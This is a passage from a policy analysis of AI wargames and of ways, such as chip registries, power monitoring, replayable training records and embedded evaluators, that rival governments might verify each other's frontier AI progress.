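The scenario most relevant to an unseen rival is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that American intelligence agencies first told players that the Chinese leadership had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that it had already achieved AGI and asked for the government's support. Players had to decide whether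 to believe either claim.

The players had no way to find out whether the Chinese programme would work, because no one at the table knew and nobody played China, so there was nobody to spy on, bluff or question. This is realistic in one way, since the Chinese leadership might not know either. It also means the exercise cannot show what follows from a wrong estimate, because the scenario never settles which estimate was right.

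The game does show how much players' responses depended on the beliefs they brought with them, since all of them had read the same report about the programme. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. According to Predd and colleagues, players' views of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that could undermine stability between the two countries. For a government in this position, a better estimate of China's progress would settle only part of the disagreement.

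The other scenarios add less, because the unknown usually isn't a rival's progress. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a key question was who or what had carried out an attack. RAND published two more sets of results in 2026. One of them, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers a scenario about AI and biological threats. It lists better monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence and counterintelligence among the capabilities the United States might need.

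The other set came from exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Groups of 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet while criminals in the scenario used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The officials depended on what the model's developer chose to tell them. A government can evidently lack information even about a model it has supported, let alone a rival's.

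Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence published in April 2025. In these exercises, one player usually represents the AI systems, and the other players have to guess what those systems want. The other games mostly ignore this unknown or leave it to a dice roll. Kokotajlo's group used the exercises to develop and check the scenario, and did not set out to compare teams that had good and bad estimates of a rival's progress.

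The table compares the four games that come closest to the argument.

| Game | What players learn about the rival | Who holds the true figure | Spying and bluffing | False estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Its level of AI, or only that it has some | Nobody, since the rival follows a script | Players can order surveillance, but the rival can't bluff | None |
| Schneider and colleagues | Whether it has access to their nuclear command | Nobody, since there is no opponent | Players can plan to send signals, but nobody answers | None given, though some teams assumed an exploit they lacked |
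| Intelligence Rising | What it publishes, and what spies discover | The facilitator | Both, and common | Can arise through deception, but nobody varies them |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | An intelligence report and a company's claim | Nobody | Neither | Possible, but the scenario never settles the truth |

### What a better test would vary

According to the argument, ignorance of a rival's AI makes a crisis more dangerous than knowledge would. To test this, a game designer has to set the rival's real strength separately from what the players believe about it. For example, Red's AI could be either level with Blue's or far ahead, and Blue's intelligence service could report either one or say that it can't tell.

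| | Blue hears that Red is level | Blue hears that Red is far ahead | Blue hears that it could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is level | Accurate | Overestimate, as in the missile gap | Honest uncertainty |
| Red is far ahead | Underestimate | Accurate | Honest uncertainty |

Comparing the two accurate cases with the two uncertain ones would avoid the flaw in the CSIS design, where knowing the rival's strength apparently also meant knowing that it was no stronger. If Blue attacks just as often when it knows that Red is far ahead as when it can't tell, the danger comes from Red's lead, and better monitoring won't remove it. If Blue attacks much more often when it can't tell, that supports the fourth premise. The two cases where Blue is wrong about Red would show whether underestimating Red makes Blue stand firm when it should give way, and whether overestimating Red makes Blue attack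 a harmless rival.

Red has to be a live team that knows its own strength. Schneider's results suggest that such a team might act more boldly when it has a secret advantage. If Red were scripted, its moves would be the same in both rows, and the difference between them would never affect Blue. A live Red could also hide its strength, reveal it or bluff, and Blue could spy on it at some risk of being caught. The designer would have to decide how reliable the spying was and tell Blue, or the players would argue about the rules.

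The size of Red's possible lead should also vary, because in the bargaining example A risked war only when the hidden capability could greatly change its odds. A designer could have Red's best AI modestly improve targeting in some games and enable Red to disarm Blue in others. If ignorance mattered equally in both, that would count against the theory. If it mattered only in the second, the CSIS experiment would have tested the kind of case where the effect was smallest.

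A further experiment is needed to test whether AI differs from missiles, which is the point of the comparison with the Cold War. Some teams should play the same crisis with the same odds, but with a hidden missile force in place of the hidden model. If they behaved like the AI teams, the problem would be hidden strength of any kind. If the AI teams behaved worse, the reason might be that players couldn't picture what the capability would do, or already had frightening ideas about it. Researchers should ask about those ideas beforehand, since the players in Two Moonshots differed so much over the first-mover advantage. They should also ask each team, before every move, how likely it thinks Red is to be ahead, because a team that attacks when it is 90 per cent sure has a different problem from one that attacks when it is 20 per cent sure.

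Such a test would need many players. Suppose that 20 per cent of Blue teams attack when they know Red's strength and 40 per cent when they don't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 80 Blue teams in each condition, or 160 in all. With five people to a team, that is 800 Blue players, plus another 800 for the Red teams. Schneider and her colleagues needed 580 players for a game without opponents. Detecting a smaller difference, or one that appeared only when Red's lead was large, would take far more.

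An easier start would be to change one rule in an existing game. Before each session of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators could toss a coin to decide whether teams may keep their research secret. They would keep the other rules the same and record every attack, along with what the attacker believed at the time. They could also stop telling players which turn is the last. Forty games would be enough to detect only a large effect, but they would still show whether the attacks on the leader that the facilitators remember become rarer or more common when everyone can see who is leading. Fearon's account of preventive war would suggest that they become more common.

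## Ways to make a rival's AI progress visible

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators could make every team's research public by changing one rule. The superpowers took more than thirty years to do something similar for missiles. Satellites provided much of the information, but the two governments also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, to stop hiding certain things from them, and to set rules for counting what couldn't be counted in photographs. Many proposals for monitoring AI borrow from these arrangements.

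### How the superpowers let each other look

Eisenhower made his Open Skies offer at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. Its terms were the same for both sides, but American bases, budgets and factories were already largely public, so Moscow would have given up far more secrecy than Washington. That secrecy also hid how few Soviet bombers could reach the United States. Khrushchev dismissed the plan as spying, and within a year American U-2s were photographing Soviet territory without permission.

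No government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory in 1957, which made it harder for the Soviet Union to object when American satellites did the same. Soviet diplomats still objected, and in 1962 they wanted the United Nations to declare spying from orbit incompatible with the peaceful use of space. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites.

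In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing missile launchers for five years. Both texts let each side check on the other with "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other sensors outside the rival's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with those sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Later arms treaties kept the ban on interference, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Neither side had to change its usual building practices, however. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos they were upgrading, Moscow complained to the joint commission that handled such disputes, and the Americans later used smaller shelters.

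Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo. Under SALT II, signed in 1979 but never approved by the US Senate, if a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet Union agreed to count all the silos in two Ukrainian missile fields this way because they looked alike, although some held single-warhead missiles. The 1991 START treaty assigned each missile type a specific number of warheads. The SS-18, the largest Soviet ICBM, had been tested with ten, so every SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it carried.

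Such a rule didn't reveal the true number of warheads, but it gave both sides a figure they could agree on. Secretly exceeding that figure was also difficult, because a government that wanted to rely on an extra warhead would have had to test it where the other side could watch. START also required each side to hand over recordings of the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and it let inspectors look at the front end of a missile. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

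These arrangements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A later Open Skies Treaty, which did allow observation flights, had already collapsed.

### What could play the same parts for AI

The 1972 agreements protected each side's existing ability to observe the other's forces. Satellites can similarly observe large data centres, but no sensor outside the laboratory can detect an algorithm or an internal model. An AI agreement would therefore have to let each side see something it could not see before, as Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection would have done.

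| Proposal for AI | Cold War counterpart | What it would show | What it would miss | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declared lists of missiles and launchers | Where new chips go | Older chips, and what anyone does with a chip | Feasible, but no international registry exists |
| Data-centre monitoring | Satellites and the ban on concealment | Whether a known site is training a model | Undeclared sites, and how good the model is | Partly, in research |
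| Checkable training records | Counting warheads under covers | That a model came from the declared run | Undeclared runs | No |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Inspectors living beside missile factories | Internal models, methods and pace | Projects elsewhere | Yes, where a company volunteers |
| Exchange of test results | Exchange of flight-test data | Performance of the models tested | Models the owner holds back | Mostly within one country |

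An agreement could include a counting rule that treats every chip in a declared data centre as if it were training full time, so nobody would have to estimate the share of chips that a developer uses for training. In the earlier invented example, only the doubt about algorithms would remain, and the range would shrink from a factor of 18 to a factor of 3. But a developer that trained on 10 per cent of its chips would be counted as doing ten times as much training as it did. If the agreement also capped training, a company that used most of its chips to serve customers would quickly reach the cap, so it would want a way to prove what its chips were doing.

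### Chip registries

A registry of AI chips would start in the factories that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and examines where each kind of check would fail. The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could register each chip, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a declared data centre.

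Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips, because nobody can yet build a secret factory that makes them. They leave politics out of the analysis. Their version would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track, so China would have to let inspectors track its chip factories or shut them down.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But its catalogue of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites reliably find only sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, 9,000 H100s could do about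 as much computing in three months as outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its best model in 2023. This is far too little to train a frontier model of 2026 in the usual way, though today's algorithms would get much more out of it. A state could also split a larger training run among several small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing difficulty for verification.

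Research on algorithms can need much less computing power. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Small clusters are of limited use, because many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, and researchers need bigger clusters to find out which. But a state could do much of the early work on undetected clusters and need a visible site only near the end.

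People may reveal more about small hidden projects than sensors do. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI, few enough for a government to watch or interview. He suggests asylum for informants' families and rewards modelled on the program of an American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. He also considers short-notice searches. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has used that right. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to inform on a secret project.

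### Watching a data centre work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have monitors continuously measure the power, heat and network traffic of every declared cluster. Power readings can help identify training. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their demand for electricity rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

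*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. It then examines a harder case, in which the inspector has only the whole site's meter and the operator tries to disguise the rhythm of its power use. Over a day of observation, the best disguise escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

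If 10 sites in 1,000 were secretly training, the meter would detect about nine of them and wrongly flag about one honest operator. About 90 per cent of alarms would be correct, compared with 17 per cent in the earlier hypothetical example of an intelligence service watching from outside. In practice the share would be lower, because other work with a regular cycle also triggers the alarm. The meter also has to be at the site, so it can't detect training at a data centre that nobody has declared or found. It can show that the chips are training a model, but not whether the model will be any good.

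A government could ask operators to log each job instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple log that labels each job as training or serving customers, and concludes that an operator could probably fake it because nobody repeats the work to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, using equipment that doesn't depend on a chip both governments trust, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a monitoring chip made by the other. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need another method to decide whether a job was allowed.

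### Records that inspectors can replay

A more ambitious idea is to have the developer prove how it trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic technique, called proof of learning. A version that also kept the model secret could work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between.
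2. It immediately gives the inspector a hash of each copy and record, so it can't change them later without detection.
3. After the run, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
4. A sealed computer loads the copy from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. The inspector learns only whether the two match.

The inspector can check a random sample of intervals instead of repeating the whole run. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 20 would catch at least one falsified interval 64 per cent of the time, and checking 50 would do so 92 per cent of the time.

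Such a record could confirm how much computing went into a declared model but could not reveal a run that the developer never declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the method still needs research and development. One difficulty is that large training runs seldom repeat exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences that a dishonest developer might exploit. Another, which Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, is that a reasoning model can gain abilities by using more computing when it answers, with no new training run to declare.

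### Evaluators and exchanged tests

A rival would not have learned from any of these methods that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. METR learned this from inside the company. Scher proposes full-time auditors inside laboratories and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Arms control inspections are another precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could monitor the factories from the gates because missiles had to leave by road or rail. AI evaluators need to be inside the laboratory because a model can be sent out over a network.

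Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. A month earlier, the company had made a similar arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Of the five proposals, only this one could directly reveal a new algorithm or an unreleased model, but it can't reveal a secret project elsewhere.

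Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, yet it is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

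A rival government would care whom the evaluators answer to. Beijing can read the evaluations that METR, an American nonprofit, publishes, but it has no inspector of its own at Anthropic and little reason to rely on METR in a crisis. An agreement between the United States and China would need evaluators whom both governments trusted, working inside AI laboratories in both countries.

Test results are easier to share. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the US government access to new models before release. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish summaries of their tests, which the Chinese government can read. But in any exchange between rivals, a government could supply results for a weaker model and leave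 out its best one. Flight-test recordings were harder to fake because each side also tracked the other's missiles with its own sensors. Letting the rival set the questions at short notice would make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, but the owner would still choose which model to test.

### When inspection reveals too much

Arms control agreements are much rarer than the cost of arms races would lead one to expect. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. An agreement is possible only if

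access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected side can safely give

They find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. Daley recalls how narrow the gap was in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

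Both sides of the condition are harder to meet for AI than in that case. An inspector could copy a model's weights, just as a spy could, and could remember a method after leaving. So the inspected side can safely give less access.

Inspectors also have to notice a forbidden training run while it is still going on. Under arms treaties, crews destroyed surplus missiles in view of satellites or inspectors, but nobody can show that every copy of an AI model has been deleted. Daley writes that detection after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning".

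Some forms of monitoring leak few secrets because they don't give inspectors access to the model. Counting chips doesn't reveal algorithms, and neither does a sealed computer that reports only whether two copies match. Daley wants every form of monitoring to work this way, with the inspected side able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites recent work that reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, though nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile state.

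An analyst might use a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Future AI could extract more from the same stored records. Better analysis improves detection, but it also gives the inspected side a reason to release fewer records, and the resulting doubt gives domestic opponents of an agreement a reason to demand more. This trade-off seems to be mildest for buildings and chips, which a rival can already partly observe, and most severe for algorithms and internal models, which it knows least about.

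The United States probably has more to lose from inspections today than China does. In 1955 the Soviet Union had more to lose, because it was a closed society with weakness to hide. The United States now has the stronger unreleased models, so an inspector who copied models would do it more harm. Chinese developers that publish their weights would mainly be protecting their methods and the models they are still training.

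Daley's argument also assumes that a lead in the AI race is likely to be brief. He imagines Washington and Beijing agreeing to declare large training runs because both would rather have warning than surprise. But a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent, which is the outcome its rival has most reason to fear, would be the least willing to reveal it, because a warning would only give the rival time to catch up or attack.

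### Outside access in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control in the accord: checks on the models, an internal team to test those checks, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

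Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would make what Anthropic does voluntarily mandatory for it and its competitors, but as American law it would not open Chinese laboratories to inspection. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. These two aims conflict over a chip registry, because China would have to declare its smuggled chips.

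The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, covers more countries. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public collection of results, and quicker warnings to each other about serious incidents. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the published results will include only "non-sensitive findings". A rival would learn something from these, but it would probably most want the findings that companies consider sensitive. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*,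 2026).

Washington and Beijing have taken a small step toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes the White House's moves in September to set it up. After an accidental break-in like the one at Hugging Face, Washington could use the hotline to explain within minutes what had happened, but Beijing would still have no inspector in the laboratory to confirm the explanation.
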